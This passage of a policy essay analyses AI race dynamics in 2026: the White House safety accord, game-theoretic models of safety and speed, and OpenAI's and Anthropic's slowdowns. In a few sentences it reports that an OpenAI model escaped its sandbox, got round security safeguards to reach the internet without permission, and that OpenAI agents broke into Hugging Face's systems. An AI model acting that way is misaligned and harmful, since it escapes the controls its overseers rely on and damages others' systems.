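The clearest example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

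- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls separately
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports

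The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but for now it creates no legal duties, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

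The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but finds it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

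The six companies already followed several of the accord's practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). A company that already employs outside evaluators gives up nothing by promising to employ them, so the promise doesn't change its payoffs. The accord could still make each company more confident that its rivals are careful, which is sometimes enough for cooperation in a stag hunt. But it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits.

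Gan applies his model of three developers to the accord. He assumes the audits lead every developer to put more of its computing power into safety research, then lets the developers choose again how much to put into capability research. The third column below follows from Gan's formulas but does not appear in his paper.

| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research in a race | Probability of catastrophe if that share had stayed at 50% | Probability of catastrophe in a race | Probability under a common rule |
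|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would cut the probability of catastrophe by 29 percentage points if the developers kept the same speed. But they speed up, which cancels almost 8 points of that reduction. More safety knowledge leaves less danger to avoid by waiting, so the developers gain less from a month of delay, while they gain as much as before from beating a rival.

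Gan gets a similar result if audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it. If safety research were 25% more productive and developers kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the cases he calculates, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Less productive safety research can also make the race faster. When Gan cuts its productivity by a quarter, developers put the maximum of 95% of their compute into capability research, because they would learn too little by waiting to make it worthwhile.

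In this model, a safety standard makes the race much less dangerous but does not slow it. Turning the accord's four layers into law would not slow it either, because each company would still choose its own speed.

The model may also understate how much a demanding safety standard slows developers down. In the last row of the table, safety and capability research together use all the compute, leaving none for customers. Gan's developers accept this because the model leaves out what they earn from customers along the way. If they instead kept 45% of their compute for customers, as in his baseline, and spent 25% on safety, only 30% would remain for capability research, and by Gan's formulas the probability of catastrophe would be about 36%. A standard that takes scarce chips away from capability research therefore also limits how fast developers can advance. The accord doesn't require any particular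 amount of safety research, though, so it may not take away many chips.

Audits could also make it easier to introduce a speed limit later, since nobody can enforce one without information from inside the companies. Amodei's outline for legislation in November 2026 includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and, separately, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

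### When safer systems invite more speed

In Gan's model, developers give back about a quarter to a third of a safety gain, but in some models they give back all of it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring one such model, in which each company can accept more risk to build a more capable system or give up some capability to build a safer one. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the tool, asks in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* why AI systems might be just as risky several years after a breakthrough in making them safe.

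Early standards could leave the race as fast or make it faster through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, though usually not fast enough to cancel the benefit. Companies have a further reason to trade added safety for performance, because better performance helps them beat their rivals.

A simple example, which doesn't come from Trager and colleagues' paper, shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two developers each choose how powerful a system to build. Every point of power adds one percentage point to the chance that the system causes a disaster, which would ruin both companies. If there is no disaster, a developer's chance of winning the market is its share of the two systems' combined power. With *r* for the risk that a developer accepts and *r*′ for its rival's, its payoff is

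(1 − *r*)(1 − *r*′) × *r*/(*r* + *r*′)

In equilibrium, each developer builds a system with 33 points of power and a 33% risk, and the chance of at least one disaster is 56%. A new method then halves the risk per point of power. If neither developer changed its plans, the chance of disaster would fall to 31%. But the payoff depends only on the risks the two accept, so the equilibrium is still at 33% each. Both developers double the power of their systems, and the chance of disaster returns to 56%. Neither is better off, since each still wins half the time.

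The result changes if developers reach a limit on how powerful a system they can build, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose that limit is 40 points. After the new method arrives, each developer goes from 33 points to 40, with a risk of 20%, and the chance of at least one disaster falls to 36%. A second method that halves each developer's risk again lowers that chance to 19%, because the developers can't use the gain to build more powerful systems. Safety research is therefore most reliably useful when companies are already going as fast as they can, and least reliably useful when they are holding back out of caution.

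A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* uses this point to defend safety work, arguing that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", which means developers are holding back a lot because of danger. The commenter doubts that they are. If they aren't, making systems safer simply reduces the risk. This reply was stronger before 2026. By November of that year, Mills reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were both withholding their most powerful models over safety. A company in that position would probably use a better safeguard to release a stronger model.

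A safety improvement is less likely to leave the world in more danger than before. Modeling Cooperation says this can happen in its model only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the improvement works equally well at every level of performance, and considers it highly unlikely in practice. Stafford and colleagues describe a different way it can happen, in which safer technology tempts a lagging state to gamble.

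*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. Whether cheaper computing power makes them safer depends on which improves faster as they buy more of it, safety or performance. A government that offered cheap computing power to companies that met its standard could therefore speed up the race.

A rule that every developer must use the new method leaves each free to use the gain to build more powerful systems even if that raises the risk, while a limit on risk allows more power only within that limit. If no system in the example could carry more than a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19% both before and after the new method, and developers could use the method to double the power of their systems without adding to the danger.

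The AI Futures Project's worked example, from which Gan took his 75% probability of catastrophe, includes a regime of this type, in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it. The forecasters judge that this would reduce the probability to about 40%. Such a cap would need risk estimates that companies and regulators could trust, and auditors don't yet have a settled way to produce them.

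### When a standard adds to the prize

A standard can also change *b*, the prize for being first in the two-player table. If it raised *b* from 1.5 to 2.5, a developer would gain more from rushing alone than from mutual care, and the developers would rush even if they trusted each other completely.

Certification could remove either the reason to be careful or the reason to rush, depending on how hard it is to earn. Suppose some large customers will buy only from a certified developer, and winning them ahead of the rival is worth 1. If a rushed system can pass the test, a developer that rushes alone wins these customers, and its payoff, *b*, rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If only a carefully tested system can pass, a developer that is careful alone wins them, and its payoff rises from 0 to 1. Care is then at least as good as rushing, whatever the rival does.

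This matters because an early certificate is likely to be easy to earn, with its standard written before anyone knows which tests catch the worst failures. Customers may also soon start asking for certificates. Deutscher reports that in 2025 the startup AIUC released a framework for auditing AI safety, with input from more than 250 executives of Fortune 500 companies, the kind of large buyers that could later insist on it.

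Faster development isn't always more dangerous, though. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that in several scenarios, rewarding developers that follow safety measures can speed up development while keeping their choices safe.

Compatibility standards might also increase the reward for winning the race, because the company behind a popular format can tune its own products to it first and steer later versions in its favour. A useful test case is the Model Context Protocol, an open format that Anthropic released in November 2024 to let AI models connect to outside software and data. OpenAI and Google later adopted it.

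The protocol would have increased the reward for leading if companies that built their tools around it then favoured Anthropic's models. But a company that has connected its files and software through an open format can also connect a rival's model with little extra work, which makes any lead easier to lose. We can't tell from the protocol's popularity which effect was larger. A proper test would compare how often customers changed models before and after adopting it, and check whether developers then released models more often.

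Even if the protocol made switching easier, it's unclear whether that would slow the race. Easy switching makes a lead less durable, which lowers the value of winning. But it also lets customers move to a better model within days, which makes a short lead more effective. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value makes the race slower and safer. If the effect of a head start doubles instead, developers put the maximum 95% of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. If both happen, the race is exactly as fast as before.

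### The developer that wants to set the standard

Amodei admits "a real tension" in his "Race to the Top", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. A developer that wants its safety practices to become the industry standard therefore has a reason to race that a purely commercial developer lacks.

Amodei believes Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough. He writes that the company has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to do what its mission required. He adds in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still influence others, though less powerfully.

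In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses that footnote to argue that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic runs two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gain in safety is too small to justify the extra speed. A company also doesn't need to lead if it can raise standards from second place or a tie for first.

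The disagreement is about how much more influence a company gains by being in first place. The history of safety frameworks supports Mowshowitz's view. When Anthropic published the first framework, many people regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as the strongest model available, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind both followed Anthropic's example. A recruit who turns down the leading company for a more careful rival in second place can also tell the leader why.

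Amodei's best reply is that only a company in front can prove that long tests don't make a company lose the race. If it tests its models for longer than anyone else and still leads, its rivals can no longer use that excuse. The early frameworks didn't provide that proof, because publishing one put little burden on a company. The argument for leading is therefore strongest for burdensome precautions, but those are also the most likely to make a company lose its lead.

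Whether a leading company speeds up its rivals probably depends on the size of its lead. In Harris and Vickers's model of patent races, competitors try harder as the gap between them shrinks, so a company that stays narrowly in front provokes more effort than one that is far ahead or well behind. Rivals may also copy a company's launches rather than its precautions, because launches are much easier to see. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to answer an unsafe move with another.

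Formal standard-setting can create the same incentive. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. If only companies at the frontier can take part, a developer that slows down may lose its say over rules that will later bind it. A government could weaken this incentive by having an independent body draft the standards, or by letting companies keep taking part after they fall behind.

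### Smaller developers and fewer rivals

*Position* (2026), a paper that supports common technical protocols for governing AI, reports a frequent objection that regulation and standards create barriers for new companies and strengthen established ones. A large developer can spread the cost of an audit over far more revenue than a startup can. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but all of a startup's $20 million budget.

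Smaller developers made a similar complaint in August 2026, after the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary system for reviewing the companies' most advanced models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" that would get early access to the most powerful models. According to one source, only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it.

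The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and not open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some makers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer products that look "government-approved". In terms of the two-player table, government review could become a part of the prize that only the largest companies can win. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump on 9 September to make the framework public.

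Nolan also reports the opposite view, that companies left out of the review will catch up more easily because they face fewer obstacles. A covered developer can give the government its model for up to 30 days before release, and its own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model during that time. That would slightly slow a leading company's internal use of its best model, while an open-weight rival would face no such limit. If such rivals are close behind, a standard that binds only the leaders could make the race closer. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the American framework doesn't cover.

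If a standard did reduce the number of frontier developers, the race might slow down, because developers race harder when they have more rivals, both in Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Competition officials, however, tend to see having many rivals as a sign of healthy competition. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic official Ryan Baasch calls it a blessing that America has at least five frontier developers, with one overtaking another on some test every week.

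But a standard is unlikely to drive out the companies that set the pace. A startup that can't afford an audit can't afford to train a frontier model either, so its departure would mostly reduce competition in cheaper products and leave the largest developers with as many serious rivals as before. A standard would slow the race by driving companies out only if it were expensive enough to remove a company at the frontier or keep a strong newcomer from reaching it.

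Gan notes that cooperation among the remaining companies may raise concerns under competition law, because the signatories meet regularly. American authorities judge work on standards by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices and output. He acknowledges that his model can't show an exemption would be harmless, because it doesn't include prices or customer demand.

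A smaller group of developers would also hold more power. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave competitive racing a 16.6% chance of causing such a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, their estimate for racing fell to between 5% and 10%, while their estimate for the concentration of power stayed above 10%. The survey collected opinions and did not ask about safety standards in particular. Its results suggest that a standard which slowed the race by sheltering a few large companies could worsen the concentration of power, which these experts expect to be harder to reduce than the danger from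 racing.

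## The attempts to slow down in autumn 2026

Most safety standards let each developer choose its own speed. In the second half of 2026, American developers began to argue about how fast they should move, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work. Though unplanned, these months are the closest thing to a test of the rival views, because the companies stated what they wanted from each other and then had to decide what to do in the meantime.

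### From the employees' statement to Amodei's plan

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior staff at Google. The statement said that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

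Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. Signing therefore required nothing of their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. This can be enough to get hunters to go after the stag together, but it doesn't change what a player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma should do.

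OpenAI was the first to slow down, pausing training in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company did this, and moved resources to safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September. Three days later Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI announced the same day that it had built an automated "research intern", according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). The Rundown AI noted that Pachocki's appeal for a slowdown did not specify which companies would take part, what would oblige them to slow down or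 who would check.

On 11 September, news broke that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival labs (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

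His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step a company can take alone.

Rival leaders endorsed the plan within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they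 only wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), relays the details:

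- **An international inspector:** a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect developers and impose safety requirements once their models passed a certain level of capability.
- **A merger:** the main labs would combine, or do their frontier research through one shared institution, and supply models to the countries taking part.
- **A single winner:** one company would get so far ahead that it could deny all the others the computing power they need.

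An inspector would change the incentives to race, a merger would remove the rivals, and a single winner would end the race. Altman favoured an inspector and called a single winner a very bad outcome. But he also told his staff that OpenAI could not let competitors gain on it while waiting for companies or governments to coordinate.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for the end of 2026 or early 2027. According to Huxiu, it would support evaluators working inside the companies and help set up incident reporting, but the founders disagreed about whether it should test models itself. On 19 October Anthropic gave itself until 15 January 2027 to propose a policy on the speed of AI research, or to explain why it would not.

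### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Anthropic went further than it had promised in September. In the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

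Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects such as alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. It could therefore afford to wait, though it now had public shareholders to satisfy.

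The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted alone is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without human guidance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei considers it a small first step towards a speed limit. In his essay, Amodei also outlined legislation that would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

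A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. The table shows how much a wait would lengthen the time between models if developers couldn't start work on each model until the previous one was available to help.

| Time between models without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% longer | 50% longer | 75% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

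These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. At three models a year, Anthropic's own rule would slow the company only slightly. If AI cut the time between models to a month, the legal version would make each step take three to four times as long. Companies would have to wait at least 60 days after training a model before using it to improve its successor, however good the models became.

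### How much time a six-week delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

The two judgments are about different things. AI Futures' earlier post defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a country or internationally. By that definition, a late start to one training run counts as pacing only if dangerous models arrive later as a result.

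A rough calculation, with invented inputs and separate from the forecasters' model, shows how a six-week hold on a training run could delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. During the hold, researchers can improve their methods on smaller models and apply them to the larger one when its run starts. If that recovers 80% of the lost time, Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities about 8 days later than it would have. If Anthropic also has only a one-in-three chance of being first to reach them, the average delay for the world is less than 3 days, because in the other cases a rival gets there on the original date.

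Moving 100 skilled people to safety work could reduce the danger even if the next model arrived on almost the same day. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing works because it gives safety time to catch up with capability, and safety can also catch up by advancing faster. The forecasters' estimate is a good reason to doubt that one company's delay slows the frontier much, but it doesn't measure what those people achieve in safety work.

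### OpenAI's limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

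OpenAI suggested perplexity, another form of pretraining loss, as the common measure of progress. A model with a perplexity of 5 is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among five equally likely options, so lower is better. Like loss, perplexity misses gains made after pretraining. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

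Amodei's outline includes a similar proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The heads of two fierce competitors therefore asked for the same type of rule on the same day. They still disagree about which measure to use and who should apply it, which is the kind of disagreement that arises when players want to match each other but prefer different standards.

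### What the other companies said and did

The endorsements of September were much more alike than the actions that followed.

| Company | What its leaders said | What it had publicly done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman backed pacing in September and shared limits in November | Paused some training in August and September, abandoned a launch and put off its stock market listing, but released GPT-6 Astra in September and two GPT-6.2 models in November |
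| Google | Hassabis said Amodei's plan pointed in the right direction | Signed the White House accord and helped plan the standards authority, but released new models in November and announced no training delay |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist signed the July statement, while Mark Zuckerberg worried that heavy regulation would burden new companies | Signed the accord but announced no training delay |
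| xAI | Musk said Amodei was right | Signed the accord but announced no training delay |

OpenAI gave up the most before 30 November. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Lotz reports that an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained access to the internet without permission. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to lose time to repair a known fault, but it is weaker evidence that the company would slow down to prevent a fault it had not yet seen, as Amodei says Anthropic did in November.

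ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. By mid-November, OpenAI had evaluators that Mowshowitz's weekly roundup, *AI #195* (2026), called "somewhat embedded". The roundup also lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were still releasing models within weeks of each other two months after their leaders had agreed to pace frontier development.

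Google, Meta and xAI announced no delays, though they may have slowed their research without saying so. But a slowdown that rivals can't see gives them no reason to slow down too.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

American antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if the companies' motive was safety. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* named this as an obstacle to the coordinated pause that Altman discussed with his staff. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

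A company that slows down on its own faces little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. The conditional promises that work better in the models are riskier, because a binding promise to slow down if rivals do is an agreement between competitors about how fast to develop their products.

ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as testing for longer or admitting evaluators, but it leaves open whether five companies could lawfully agree on a maximum speed. Legislation such as Amodei's waiting period would avoid that legal question, because companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with each other. Antitrust law therefore gives companies an honest reason to ask for regulation instead of a private deal, but also an excuse if they would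 rather not slow down.

### The argument about Chinese developers

Even a law that bound every American company would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Curi and colleagues quote the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Tan's argument rests on the same assumption, that the rival is certain to rush. Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change of attitude in China, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence.

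Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wrote in September that American companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow down, and that if democracies slow down more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead. His reasoning supports a limited slowdown. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep advancing at the Americans' old speed. American companies could then stop completely for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before losing the lead. If they all stopped for six weeks, they would use up about a quarter of it. Anthropic's delay alone doesn't reduce the lead as long as another American company is level with it and keeps going.

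America's lead over China can also grow, which is partly why Amodei wants to keep the American export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Chinese restraint would still be worth having, since a disaster could spread across borders. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. So far the two governments have taken a smaller step. In September the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents, which doesn't restrain either side but could help each learn of the other's accidents.

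### Which game the record fits

Much of what the companies said fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game such as the stag hunt, since in both, a developer has no reason to hold back while it expects its rivals to race. In either game, we should therefore expect the July statement, the endorsements of Amodei's plan and Altman's remark that OpenAI could not give up ground. We should also expect Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days alone while asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90. A company needs such a law to remove the gain from cheating if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, but perhaps only to be sure that its rivals will wait if it is in a stag hunt.

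The November releases fit a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt. If the companies had only been waiting to learn that their rivals also wanted to slow down, the declarations of 12 September should have largely solved the problem, since Farrell and Saloner found that talk is enough when firms want the same change. Yet the companies kept releasing models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays in training. A stag hunt can still explain this if the companies didn't believe each other, which is plausible because none of them could see how fast the others were working.

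Rivals' response to OpenAI's pause is similar evidence. They knew from mid-August that OpenAI had stopped part of its frontier training. In a stag hunt, a rival's restraint makes holding back more attractive, but Anthropic announced no training delay until 30 November, and METR's evaluators concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. However, OpenAI had paused to deal with an accident, and it released Astra during the pause. Its rivals had good reason to expect it to return to full-speed development soon, so this was a poor test of whether they would match lasting restraint.

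The acceptance of outside evaluators fits a coordination game better. A company that intended to race whatever its rivals did would gain little from letting evaluators observe its speed, since they might reveal that it was racing. A company that would hold back if others did needs to prove that it is holding back, and wants the others to prove it too. Schulman's remark about common knowledge and OpenAI's proposal of a shared measure also fit a coordination game. But the companies had another reason to appear open. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose.

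Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. It would be a mistake in a one-round prisoner's dilemma but could make sense in a stag hunt if Anthropic expected others to follow, and Amodei presents the company's measures as first steps towards rules for everyone. But the delay may also have barely reduced Anthropic's chance of winning. In Gan's model, a developer level with two rivals has a 33.3% chance of winning the prize. Falling six weeks behind them would cut that to about 31%, and falling eight days behind, as in the calculation above, only to 32.9%. If so, a modest gain in reputation, or in influence over the coming legislation, could outweigh the loss in either game.

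Rivals' next decisions will be more informative. OpenAI responded on 30 November with a proposal rather than a delay of its own, but by 5 December Anthropic's rivals had had less than a week to respond. If OpenAI or Google also delays a large training run while Anthropic's is on hold, and no accident forces the delay, that would be good evidence that developers will match restraint they can see. If they use the six weeks to move ahead, a prisoner's dilemma will look more likely, though they might also do this because they think the danger is small.
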